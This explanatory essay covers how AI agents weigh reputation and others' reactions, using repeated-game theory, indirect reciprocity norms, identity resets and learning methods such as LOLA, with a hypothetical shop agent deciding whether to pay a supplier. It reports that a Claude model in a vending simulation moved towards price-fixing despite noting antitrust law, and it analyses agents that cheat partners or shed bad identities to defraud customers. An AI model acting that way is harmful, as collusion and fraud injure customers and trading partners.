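# How AI Agents Reason About Reputation and Other Agents' Reactions

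## What it means for an agent to reckon with others' reactions

Reputation is what others believe about an agent based on its past conduct, whether they saw it or heard about it. People act on these beliefs by returning to a shop that treated them well, refusing credit to a customer who never paid, and telling their friends. Anyone who expects such reactions has an incentive to behave well even when cheating would bring in more money today. Biologists and economists have long studied how much human cooperation depends on this incentive.

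The same topic now comes up for artificial agents, mainly language-model agents. These are programs in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses a series of actions, such as sending messages, making payments or calling other software. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) noted that AI systems had begun to interact autonomously and adapt to one another, while developers still tested them in isolation. The researchers warned that difficulty in forming trust or a reputation can keep such agents, and the people who deal with them, from reaching bargains that would benefit both sides.

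### Three agents and an unpaid delivery

Suppose an AI agent buys stock for a small shop. A supplier has delivered $400 worth of coffee on credit, and the agent finds that it can keep the coffee and never pay. Trade with this supplier normally earns the shop $50 a week.

Companies have already given AI agents this kind of job. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had an agent run a shop in its office, with a database for tracking suppliers, deliveries and orders. Fortune (2026) reported that the company Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of whole shops and cafés, where a lead agent delegates procurement to a subordinate one.

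A short-sighted maximiser in the buyer's place compares the money the shop will have tonight if the agent pays and if it doesn't. Not paying leaves the shop $400 better off, so the agent keeps the coffee and doesn't pay.

A far-sighted maximiser has the same goal, money for the shop, but it also counts later losses. If it doesn't pay the supplier for the coffee, she stops delivering and the shop loses $50 a week, which wipes out the gain in eight weeks. She also talks to other wholesalers, who may start asking for cash up front. So the agent pays, but only because paying leaves the shop with more money. If the shop is to close on Friday, or the supplier has lost the invoice and will never notice, the shop does better by not paying, and the agent keeps the coffee without paying for it.

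A norm follower never gets as far as the sum. A norm is a shared standard of conduct that members of a group expect of one another and may enforce, and "pay for what you take" is about as widespread as norms get. This agent does not treat keeping the goods as an option, and it pays on the Friday the shop closes too. (Researchers disagree about what goes on inside such an agent: whether it has absorbed a rule, copies its neighbours, or gives compliance some weight of its own.)

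In ordinary circumstances, the far-sighted maximiser and the norm follower act the same way, as would an agent that simply cared about the supplier and did not want her to lose $400. This is much of the reason the evidence is hard to interpret.

### Maximising one number does not mean ignoring others

An agent built to maximise a single quantity, such as profit, can still take account of how others react to its conduct, as the example of the far-sighted buyer shows. A little notation helps explain why such an agent sometimes fails to do so.

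Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed programs that learn by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a numerical reward. Each program cares only about its own total. The value Q it expects from taking action a in situation o is

Q(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ · Σ T(o, a, o′) · Q(o′, g(o′))

R is the agent's immediate reward. The sum is over the possible next situations o′, T is the probability of each, and g is the rule the agent follows from then on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to an immediate one.

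If γ is zero, only R is left, which gives the short-sighted buyer. An agent with a high γ makes the same choice if it assumes that the supplier will act the same way next month whether or not it pays, though this case is easier to miss. T is then the same for both options, so the second term cancels out of the comparison and the choice again depends only on today's $400. This agent may plan years ahead, but its plan leaves out other people's reactions.

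An agent has to consider both the future and how others will react to its actions. Geng and colleagues proved that when purely self-interested learners do both, they can settle into stable cooperation without any kindness added to their reward, provided that they value the future enough given the costs and benefits involved.

One of the two kinds of learner they studied keeps only a table of how well each action has turned out in each situation. It doesn't represent the partner as someone who gets angry or spreads stories. But the partner's reactions affect the table through the rewards that follow, so the learner ends up acting as if it foresaw them. "Having reactions in the model" can therefore mean either an explicit forecast or just a habit shaped by past reactions.

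### The games

Most of the evidence comes from games much barer than a shop. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

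If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 points for defecting and 2 for cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting earns more points either way, yet two players who both see this get 1 point each when they could have had 2. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating but all would be better off if all cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

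In the donation game, only one player makes a decision. A donor chooses whether to pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. The game is closely related to the prisoner's dilemma in the table above. If two players start with one point each and each acts as donor to the other, with c = 1 and b = 2, the four outcomes are exactly the same. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* describes this donor and recipient setup as the standard framework for studying how people treat those who have helped others.

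The coffee case is slightly different because the supplier has already acted. Economists model this with a trust game between a sender, here the supplier, and a receiver, here the shop's agent. In the version Milinski (2016) describes in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, the sender may hand over €10, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver then sends back as much or as little of the €30 as they like.

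All of these games reward the short-sighted buyer when strangers play them once and never hear of each other again. This changes when somebody can react in a later round. Direct reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner treated you, as when a supplier stops delivering to a shop that didn't pay. Experimenters usually hide which round is the last, because players who know they are in the final round have no reaction to fear. Tewolde and colleagues decide at random after every round whether to play another. The chance of another round, called the continuation probability δ, is 0.8 in their main experiments, which gives five rounds on average.

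Indirect reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner treated others. Milinski breaks it into two steps: A sees B help C, and then A helps B. In the shop example, the other wholesalers practice it when they ask for cash. Milinski quotes the biologist David Haig's remark that direct reciprocity requires a face and indirect reciprocity a name. The name is easily lost, because someone has to carry it from one encounter to the next. To isolate indirect reciprocity, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses a repeated donation game in which no two language-model agents meet more than once. If a self-interested donor gives anything in this game, it must be because of what third parties will later do.

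A record of only who helped and who refused can mislead. A wholesaler may think worse of a coffee supplier after reading that she "refused to deliver", when the shop she refused never pays. Higher-order reputation information also includes whom the agent helped or refused and what that party had done before. In mathematical work on reputation, "social norm" often has a related, narrow meaning. Geng and colleagues use it for the rule that determines a donor's new standing from the donor's action and both players' current standing.

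The games also clearly show an agent leaving reactions out of its reasoning. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had language models play thirty rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against programmed partners. Some were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in text before they answer, so the experimenters could read their reasoning. In this game, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and the cooperating partner got nothing. In one passage, the model Qwen3-8B wrote p for the chance that its partner would cooperate and calculated an expected 3p for cooperating and 4p + 1 for defecting. It defected because the second is larger for every possible p. In another passage, from the fourteenth round of a game, it used the partner's past moves to estimate p at about one half and again looked only one round ahead.

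The algebra is fine. The mistake is the letter p, which stands there as a fact about the partner, like the weather, when the partner's next move depended on what the model did in this one. Jung and colleagues then put one sentence in front of the instructions, a reminder that the best choice for a single round may not bring the highest total over the game. They changed neither the payoffs nor the rules. Before the reminder the model cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous partners than with extortionate ones. Afterwards the gap was 80 points. An instruction-tuned model, trained to follow requests but not to reason at length first, showed no such improvement. So the reasoning model was able to play the long game and, left alone, often didn't. (The sentence may also have worked as a plain hint about what the experimenters hoped to see. A single reminder can't rule that out.)

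### Three questions to put to every study

How often an agent cooperates says little about why. Jung and colleagues make the point about scores: a player that retaliates when a partner cheats it and a player that lets itself be exploited can finish on the same total. Three questions get further:

1. Does the agent respond to another's record?
2. Does it behave differently when its own record is at stake?
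3. Does a prediction of the reaction cause the choice?

Responding to another agent's record is easy to confuse with guarding one's own. When a donor helps someone with a good name, the donor may be rewarding that person, or may want to be seen helping. Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, found a way to separate these motives in people. Eighty students in Zurich played eighty periods of a donation game in which a donor who helped gave up 6 points and the recipient received 15. At any time, only half of the students had a public score that later donors would see. Engelmann and Fischbacher compare the others to visitors to a small town who stay long enough to hear the gossip but leave before any gossip about them spreads.

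When recipients had public scores, donors helped 74% of the time if their own scores were public and 37% if they were private. That difference is due to image concern, where an agent changes its conduct because others will see it. Donors with private scores also helped more when the recipient had a better record, even though they had nothing to gain by it. So people evidently both protect their own reputations and reward others for good ones. About 15% of the players looked after their own score without rewarding anyone else's, and they earned more than the rest.

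Jung and colleagues made a similar separation in tests of language models. Each model played a single round with a stranger whose public score was between −5 and +5. Half the time, they told the model that future opponents would see its choice, and half the time that its choice was anonymous. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. Making the model's choice public raised cooperation by only 12 points for reasoning models and 4 points for instruction-tuned models.

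Going by those figures, the models gave much more weight to other agents' records than to their own. I would not rely on the second pair of numbers, however, because each game lasted only one round. The promised future opponents never arrived, so a model playing for points in that round had nothing to gain by taking them into account. The five models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters.

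Causation is the last of the three and the hardest to show, because the same act can have different motives. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* gives the case of a person who doesn't particularly want to lend money to a neighbour, but does so because a good reputation in the street will be useful when they need help themselves. Someone who likes lending would make the same loan.

An agent that behaves better in public may be predicting how others will react, or it may have learned from human writing that one behaves better in public. Engelmann and Fischbacher raise a similar concern about their subjects, whose generosity in private might reflect habits suited to situations where reputation counts, or a wish to look good to the experimenter. In simulations, cooperation can even be a mistake. Geng and colleagues describe learners that keep cooperating in a one-shot game only because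 they have explored too little to discover that defecting gives a higher payoff.

Language models state reasons that researchers can read. Tewolde and colleagues used one model to check the others' written reasoning for fifteen kinds of justification. Where the rules made cooperation worthwhile, the most common were the player's own gain and strategic equilibrium. These reasons seem to fit an agent that maximises its long-term gain, but in the games with changing partners and visible records, cooperation rose when the chance of further rounds fell. An agent that cooperates for the sake of those rounds would do the opposite. A model can also mention a consideration without changing its behaviour much. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model, running a simulated business, recognised that price-fixing could break US antitrust law and later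 moved towards similar coordination anyway.

Better evidence comes from changing the expected reaction while keeping everything else the same. Milinski describes human groups who alternated between paying into a common pot and playing a helping game in which the others could reward those who had paid. Contributions to the pot held up until the experimenters announced that there would be no more helping rounds, then collapsed. In the shop example, the experimenter could tell the agent that the supplier retires on Friday and speaks to no other wholesaler. The far-sighted maximiser should now keep the coffee without paying, while the norm follower should still pay. With a language model, however, the experimenter can change the expected reaction only by changing the prompt, and the model may be responding to the wording itself. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to collect the agent's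 forecast of what the supplier will do and show that its choice varies with that forecast even when the wording stays the same.

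## When game theory says that reputation pays

The far-sighted buyer in the coffee shop pays because it expects to lose more later by cheating than it would gain tonight. That expectation is sometimes wrong. Whether it is right depends mostly on how long the relationship is likely to last and who else will hear about the unpaid bill, and both can be quantified.

### What an unpaid invoice costs

Take a smaller order than before, to keep the sums short. The shop can keep $100 worth of coffee without paying, and trade with this supplier earns it $20 a month. After each month there is a chance δ that trade could go on for another month. Otherwise it ends for reasons that have nothing to do with the invoice, say because the supplier retires. If the shop cheats, she never delivers again. The shop then loses $20 next month with probability δ, another $20 the month after with probability δ², and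 so on:

20δ + 20δ² + 20δ³ + … = 20δ/(1 − δ)

At δ = 0.9, the shop can expect nine more months of trade, so the loss is $180 and the agent should pay. At δ = 0.8, it can expect four more months, so the loss is $80 and an agent that cares only about money should keep the coffee without paying. The gain and loss are equal when 20δ = 100(1 − δ), which gives δ = 5/6, or about 0.83. An agent that also prefers money now to money later has to multiply δ by its discount factor, which makes cheating more attractive.

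Now suppose that four other suppliers trade with the shop on the same terms, and that all of them would stop if they learned of the fraud. At δ = 0.8, the loss rises from $80 to $400. If the fraud comes out with probability p, and all five suppliers then learn of it, the expected loss is 400p. This reaches $100 at p = 0.25, and from there on cheating no longer pays.

A much smaller chance of being found out is enough if the supplier is certain to notice and the only doubt is whether the other four will hear. Her reaction costs the shop $80, and theirs would cost it another $320. A one-in-sixteen chance that they hear adds an expected loss of $20, which is the remaining $20 needed to deter cheating. So a relationship that is too short to keep the shop honest on its own can be enough when there is also a small chance that others will hear.

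### The same partner again

The prisoner's dilemma works the same way. In the table given earlier, mutual cooperation pays 2 points each, mutual defection 1, and lone defection 3. Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects, and from then on defect forever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

and one who defects now expects

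3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ must be at least 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues used δ = 0.8, at which cooperating yields 10 points and defecting yields 7. If each player can give up c points in every round to give the other b points, the threshold is c/b, which is again 1/2 when c = 1 and b = 2.

Grim trigger is only one of many arrangements that can last. The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it for years before anyone published it. It says that if players value the future enough and can see what the others did, any pattern of play can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets more from it than the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

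In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst a partner can do is defect in every round, which leaves a player with 1 point per round. So any pattern that gives both players more than 1 point on average can be sustained, including unfair ones. For example, one player could always cooperate while the other defects in every third round. The first would average 4/3 points and the second 7/3. If the first player is patient, accepting this is better than setting off permanent defection.

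Permanent defection is also an equilibrium. If a partner will always defect, a player who cooperates loses a point each round without changing the partner's behavior. This is true whether δ is 0.5 or 0.99. Tewolde and colleagues prove that patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to some equilibrium of the one-shot game, whether they keep the same partner or meet new ones with sufficiently full records. They add that defection by everyone remains an equilibrium in all these settings.

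The thresholds therefore show when cooperation can be worthwhile for a selfish agent, and leave open whether two selfish agents will arrive at it. An agent that defects at δ = 0.8 may have failed to look ahead. It may also have looked ahead perfectly well and expected its partner to defect. (Whether language models respond to δ at all is a matter for experiment.)

### Strangers with records

When no two agents meet twice, someone other than the victim has to punish wrongdoers. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a simple model of this. As Milinski describes it, each player has an image score that goes up by one point for every act of help and down by one for every refusal, and players help only those with a positive score.

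How much do donors need to know? Let q be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, and suppose that donors help unless they know something bad. Players who all behave like this pay c when they are donors and receive b when they are recipients, a net gain of b − c. A lone player who never helps saves the cost and still receives b from every donor who hasn't heard, or b(1 − q) on average. Helping does better when

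b − c > b(1 − q), that is, when q > c/b.

This is the earlier threshold with q in place of δ. Milinski describes an experiment with Swiss students in which a gift cost the donor 2 francs and gave the recipient 4. By the formula, donors would need to know the recipient's record more than half the time, and the experimenters showed it to them every time.

The derivation assumes that donors refuse known cheats, but image scoring gives them a reason not to. Say a wholesaler turns away the shop that never pays. Her score drops by a point, just as it would if she had turned away an honest customer, and the next firm that checks it may refuse her. To protect her score, she should serve the cheat. Once enough wholesalers reason this way, cheating no longer carries a penalty. Tewolde and colleagues call players who leave the punishing to others second-order free riders, a group that includes anyone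 who always cooperates.

Mistakes make matters worse, because a donor who tries to help and fails still loses a point. Others then refuse to help that donor and lose points for refusing. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* describes how theorists after Nowak and Sigmund showed that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once such errors occur.

The repair is higher-order information, which shows whom the donor refused. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, sort the possible rules by how much information they use. A first-order norm, such as image scoring, judges the donor by the action alone. A second-order norm also uses the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm adds the donor's own reputation before the act. Here is how image scoring compares with two second-order norms, called simple standing and stern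 judging:

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | good | good | good |
| Refused a good recipient | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | good | good | bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | bad | good | good |

The bottom row matters most. Under either second-order norm, the wholesaler can refuse to serve the cheat and keep her good reputation. Under stern judging, her reputation also suffers if she serves him.

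A third-order norm needs a verdict for eight cases, because the donor and the recipient can each be good or bad and the donor can help or refuse. That allows 2⁸ = 256 sets of verdicts. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all of them, together with the ways donors might act on them, and found eight combinations that keep cooperation stable. Researchers call these the leading eight, and they include simple standing and stern judging. Under all eight, helping a good recipient earns a good reputation, refusing one earns a bad reputation, and good donors refuse to help bad recipients. The eight differ mainly in how they judge other behaviour towards bad recipients.

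The theorem by Tewolde and colleagues depends on the same distinction. They prove that when the record also covers what a partner's earlier partners had done, cooperation can last in an equilibrium where carrying out each punishment is in the punishing player's interest. When the record covers only the partner's own interactions, they prove only that no player gains by being the only one to depart from the cooperative plan. Some of the threats that sustain the plan might then not be in a player's interest to carry out.

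Wei and colleagues note that the bad equilibrium, in which everyone always defects, is stable under any norm. They also analyzed groups in which agents contribute to a common pot and a player may face good and bad partners at the same time. Cooperation in these groups is most robust under a strict rule, which they sum up as "all good, help; one bad, halt". In groups of three, 128 norms fit this rule, and 12 of them have a tipping point. Under those 12, if too few members start with a good reputation, almost everyone ends up counted as bad and almost nobody contributes. In pairs, reputations recover from any starting point.

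### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees about who is good. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to a central authority that watches everyone and assigns reputations. A marketplace with a single public ledger of ratings comes close to this arrangement, unlike a group of agents that keep their own notes or rely on what other agents tell them.

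*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested the leading eight without the central authority. Each simulated player kept a private list of who was good or bad. Players saw 90% of the interactions between others and misread 5% of what they saw.

A single mistake about someone's reputation can lead to further disagreements. Suppose that Ann wrongly believes Bob is a cheat and refuses to help him. She thinks she was right to refuse, but everyone else thinks Bob is honest, so they now consider Ann bad. People will then disagree about whoever next helps or refuses Ann. Stern judging is especially vulnerable to this problem because, under that rule, helping a bad player is bad, and so is refusing to help a good one. In the simulations, players who used it ended up assigning reputations more or less at random.

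Four of the eight norms had another weakness. They give a good reputation to a bad player who refuses to cooperate with another bad player, so defectors can regain a good reputation just by meeting each other. Players who followed these norms considered 31% to 50% of permanent defectors good.

Hilbe and colleagues then let each of the eight norms compete with players who always cooperate and players who always defect. Strategies that earned more spread by imitation, and help gave the recipient five times what the donor gave up. Those same four norms, including simple standing and stern judging, survived less than 1% of the time. Only consistent standing did well, prevailing 89% of the time. Under this norm, each situation has exactly one right action, and two players with bad reputations should help each other, which gives them a way to regain good ones. Yet even where consistent standing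 was common, the cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%.

These numbers come from particular settings, and theorists have since looked for more robust norms. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* replaces the good-or-bad label with a graded one, so that a single error doesn't necessarily turn a good reputation into a bad one. Agents that exchange gossip still need to agree, at least roughly, about what happened in the past.

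### Partners of unknown type

All the arguments so far depend on the players not knowing which round will be the last. If both players know that a prisoner's dilemma lasts exactly thirty rounds, both defect in round thirty. Nothing they do in round twenty-nine can then change round thirty, so they defect in round twenty-nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

People often cooperate in such games anyway. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson offered an explanation in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982). They supposed that each player sees a small chance that the other always plays tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. A selfish player who defects early reveals that it is selfish and loses the other's cooperation for the rest of the game, so it does better to play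 tit for tat until the end is near. They proved that the number of rounds in which anybody defects stays below a fixed limit, however long the game is, so even two selfish players cooperate most of the time in a long enough game.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine took the idea further in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989). They studied one long-lived player who meets a series of partners, each of whom plays once and knows the history. For example, the shop might choose between good and cheap beans every morning. The day's customer can't tell which it has chosen, and buys a large bag if good beans seem at least as likely as cheap ones, or a single cup if they don't. After the purchase, everyone learns which beans the shop chose.

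Suppose customers start with a 1% belief that the shop is the kind that always uses good beans. Each time a customer puts the chance of good beans below one half and the shop uses them anyway, Bayes' rule at least doubles that belief. After six such days it is at least 64%, so customers must then think good beans more likely than cheap ones. A shop that sticks to good beans therefore loses the large sale on at most six days. If the shop is patient enough, those days hardly matter, and in every equilibrium it earns nearly as much as it would if it could commit to good beans from the start. Without customers' small initial belief, the folk theorem allows almost any outcome, so the shop has no such guarantee.

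Even if the shop in this example is entirely selfish, it gains by acting like an honest one for as long as customers respond to its record.

The argument also holds only if others can see the good conduct. A supplier who never delivers on credit never finds out whether the shop would pay, and one who has only risked $20 has learnt little about whether it would pay a $2,000 debt.

A software agent's type depends largely on the model that runs it, so a supplier who has dealt with fifty shops run by the same model knows something about the fifty-first before that shop has bought anything. But an operator can also replace the model and keep the name, and then a two-year record of paying on time describes the old agent, not the new one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists such model swapping among the threats to agent identity, alongside owners who disclaim responsibility for what their agents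 did.

### Names that cost nothing

The prospect of a bad reputation deters people only if they can't escape it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked what happens to cooperation when anyone can take a new name for free, as people could on the internet forums and auction sites of the time.

In their model, strangers meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the victim loses 1. A public record shows what every name has done, and a fraction α of the players leaves for good after each round. If names are permanent, a simple rule supports full cooperation as long as α is at most 1/2: cooperate with newcomers and with veterans who followed the rule last time, and defect against veterans who broke it. (Since 1 − α is the chance of playing again, this is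 once more a continuation probability of at least 1/2.)

The rule fails when players can change names freely, because a player can defect, collect 2 points, return as a newcomer whom everybody trusts, and do it again. One fix is for everyone to stop cooperating permanently as soon as anybody defects. In theory that sustains full cooperation, but a single typing error or vandal would end cooperation for everyone.

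The convention that survives requires newcomers to cooperate with established players and accept poor treatment in return until they have a record of their own. A cheat who changes names has to go through this again. With these payoffs, a newcomer who cooperates while a veteran defects gets −1 for the round instead of 1. That two-point loss outweighs the one point gained by cheating, provided that the player is likely enough to still be in the game when it comes. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium achieves much more cooperation than this one. Honest newcomers are distrusted too, because dishonest players can pose as new.

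In the shop example with δ = 0.9, losing the supplier for good costs the agent $180, which is enough to deter a $100 fraud. If the agent can return under a new name and get credit again after three months, it loses only about $49, so the fraud is profitable. Suppliers would have to refuse credit to every new name for eight months to raise the loss to about $103, above the $100 gain. Honest new shops would then also have to wait eight months for credit.

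Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, apply this reasoning to markets where AI agents sell services and can drop an identity that has gone bad. Their agent has a reputation with two parts, how good its ratings are and how long a history stands behind them, and both bring in more business. At any moment it can go on working honestly, or take what customers have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. In simplified form, cheating pays when

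what it can take now + the value of a fresh start − the cost of resetting > the value of carrying on.

The sums above hold the gain from cheating at $100, but in their model the gain grows with reputation. An agent with a better reputation has more to lose, but it also has more to steal because customers trust it with more. A shop with a spotless record may get $5,000 of coffee on credit, while a new shop gets $100. Whether a better reputation makes an agent more honest or more dangerous depends on whether its potential loss or its potential gain grows faster.

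One remedy is a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. Gatta and colleagues show that tying up money this way also makes honest work more expensive and can change how much effort the agent puts into it. Friedman and Resnick found that entry fees make newcomers trustworthy but shut out people who would have gained little from taking part. They preferred a certificate that gives each person one name per community, unconnected to their real identity, so that cheats could not get a new name and honest members could stay anonymous.

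That solution relies on being able to count people, and agents are harder to count. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that proofs of personhood based on the body or on social ties do not carry over to AI agents, whose abilities an operator can duplicate at almost no cost, and that no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct. An operator could run a hundred agents and have them recommend one another. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses tying agents to a user's identity, so that the user answers for what they do. In the shop example, the debt would then follow the owner whatever name the agent used next. This would reduce the privacy that Friedman and Resnick wanted to keep, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* accepts that such binding won't suit every use.

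### Learning what a partner will do

In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but this doesn't explain how agents that don't know each other's strategies at the start would reach one. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, 1993) gives a famous answer. Its players start with beliefs about how the others play, update them by Bayes' rule as the game goes on, and always choose the best response to their current beliefs. If each player's initial beliefs give some probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition called a grain of truth, the players' predictions become accurate and play comes close to an equilibrium.

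John Nachbar later showed that players often cannot both hold beliefs that broad and respond perfectly in every possible situation. Thomas Norman avoided this problem for many games by requiring players to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) adapts this line of work to language-model agents. These agents pick their words partly at random, so they don't reliably choose the best response. Kang supposes instead that an agent samples one hypothesis about its partner, with probability equal to its belief in that hypothesis, and then plans its best response to it.

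This loses some payoff compared with weighing all the hypotheses together, and Kang proves a limit on the loss. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the loss is at most the probability that two hypotheses drawn independently from the agent's beliefs would differ. If the agent assigns a 90% probability to its partner playing grim trigger and a 10% probability to its partner always defecting, that limit is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. The loss shrinks towards zero as evidence builds up for one hypothesis.

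Kang derives the main theorem from this. If all the agents in an endlessly repeated game reason in this way and certain assumptions hold, then with probability one their play eventually gets, and stays, as close as one likes to an equilibrium of the rest of the game. The agents need no special training. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes and doesn't specify which equilibrium, so two agents that defect forever also satisfy it.

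How far ahead agents plan affects which equilibria they can reach. Kang shows that agents that predict and respond to only their partner's next move settle on an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. Qwen3-8B made the same error in its algebra when it treated its partner's next move as given.

Kang tested the idea by having the model Qwen 3.5-27B play against a copy of itself in five games. These included the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which a seller chose between high and low quality while a buyer decided whether to buy. Depending on the method, the model named its move directly with its reasoning switched off, predicted its partner's next move first, or worked inside a program that planned ahead. Under every method, Kang told the model to expect its partner to follow a particular cooperative strategy, with a set punishment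 for cheating. Each method had twenty runs per game, and each run lasted at least 200 rounds.

Near the end of the runs, the planning version followed the cooperative path at least 99.5% of the time in every game, and the other two never did. When Kang hid the payoffs, so that the agents had to learn them from noisy results, the planning version still followed that path 73% to 79% of the time, and the others no more than 15%.

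The experiment supports the claim that planning ahead sustains cooperation. It is weaker evidence about what language models do by themselves, because the surrounding program did much of the planning. The model chose a label for its partner's strategy from a short list, and the program then simulated various replies to that strategy and selected the best. Kang describes the result as a test of whether agents can carry out a cooperative plan once they hold favourable beliefs. That description is fair because the instructions had supplied those beliefs.

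The theorem also relies on strong assumptions. Everyone must see every action. The agent's list of candidate strategies must include the partner's true one, and play must eventually rule out any wrong candidate that would call for a different response. Cooperation can fail to do this because, while both sides cooperate, a partner who would retaliate looks exactly like one who would forgive anything, and a selfish agent should exploit the forgiving one. Kang verifies the condition for a small, purpose-built list of strategies. Two copies of one model using the same list are about the easiest case, whereas an agent in an open market would meet partners whose strategies nobody had listed.

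Kang cites research suggesting that language models update on examples in their prompt roughly according to Bayes' rule, at least when the source of the examples stays the same. Kang also cites work in which the models' decisions don't match their stated probabilities. A partner that learns doesn't necessarily violate the theorem's assumptions, because the way it reacts to each history can stay fixed while its moves change. But an operator who swaps the partner's model halfway through can violate them, because what the agent has learnt by then concerns the old model.

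## Simulations of agents trained by trial and error

Agents trained by reinforcement learning start without the ability to predict a partner or plan a reply, which Kang's agents had before the first round. They act more or less randomly at first, play a game thousands of times, and shift a little after each batch towards whatever earned more points. Simulations of such agents can show whether, and under what conditions, they learn to take account of others' reactions from reward alone.

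### Why two learners usually end up defecting

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, five probabilities determine how a simple agent behaves. One is the probability that it cooperates in the first round, and the other four are the probabilities that it cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round. Researchers call this set a policy. A learning agent estimates how slightly raising or lowering each probability would change its total score, then moves each one in the direction that increases the score.

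At the start, both policies are close to random, so the partner's next move hardly depends on what the agent just did. With the payoffs in the earlier table, an agent that defects against such a partner gains one extra point every round and loses nothing later, so both agents learn to defect more. Once both defect nearly all the time, an agent that tries cooperating loses a point, so both keep defecting.

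*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that pairs of independent learners usually end up defecting against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even when they can calculate their expected total rewards exactly. The paper attributes this to each learner treating the other as a static part of the environment, although the other is learning too. An agent that defects teaches its partner not to cooperate, but it doesn't account for this effect because its calculation holds the partner's policy fixed.

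Geng and colleagues proved that self-interested learners can settle into stable cooperation, so the difficulty is reaching it from a random start. Researchers have tried giving agents reputations and making them account for how their partners learn.

### Anticipating the partner's next lesson

The method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, known as LOLA, changes what the learner maximises. Let θ₁ stand for the numbers that set agent 1's policy, θ₂ for its partner's, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the total agent 1 can expect. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁ while treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA learner raises its expected total after the partner's next learning step:

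V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here η is the size of the partner's step, and the derivative says which way the partner will move to raise its own total. If each policy is a single number and the steps are small, the LOLA learner moves θ₁ in the direction

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

An ordinary learner uses only the part before the plus sign. The term after it is how much agent 1 gains when its partner's behaviour shifts, multiplied by how much agent 1's behaviour changes the direction in which the partner learns.

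In the coffee shop example, suppose a delivery costs the supplier $100, the coffee is worth $300 to the shop, and the price is $200. The supplier delivers on credit with probability q, and the shop pays with probability r. In hundreds of dollars, the shop's expected payoff is q(3 − 2r) and the supplier's is q(2r − 1). Suppose both probabilities are currently one half.

If the shop is an ordinary learner, its income changes at a rate of −2q, or −1, as it pays more often, so it learns to pay less often. Once r drops below one half, the supplier loses money on the average delivery and learns to stop delivering, which ends trade and leaves both worse off.

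A LOLA shop also accounts for how its behavior will change the supplier's next learning update. The shop's payoff rises at a rate of 3 − 2r = 2 as she delivers more often, and her incentive to deliver rises at a rate of 2 as r increases. Multiplying these rates by her learning step size, η, gives an extra term of 4η, so the total is −1 + 4η. If η is greater than 1/4, the shop learns to pay more often. It still places no value on her income in itself.

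In the simulations by Foerster and colleagues, two LOLA agents learned to cooperate by playing tit for tat. A LOLA agent also scored higher than an ordinary learner when they played each other. In a tournament among several learning methods, LOLA had the highest average score.

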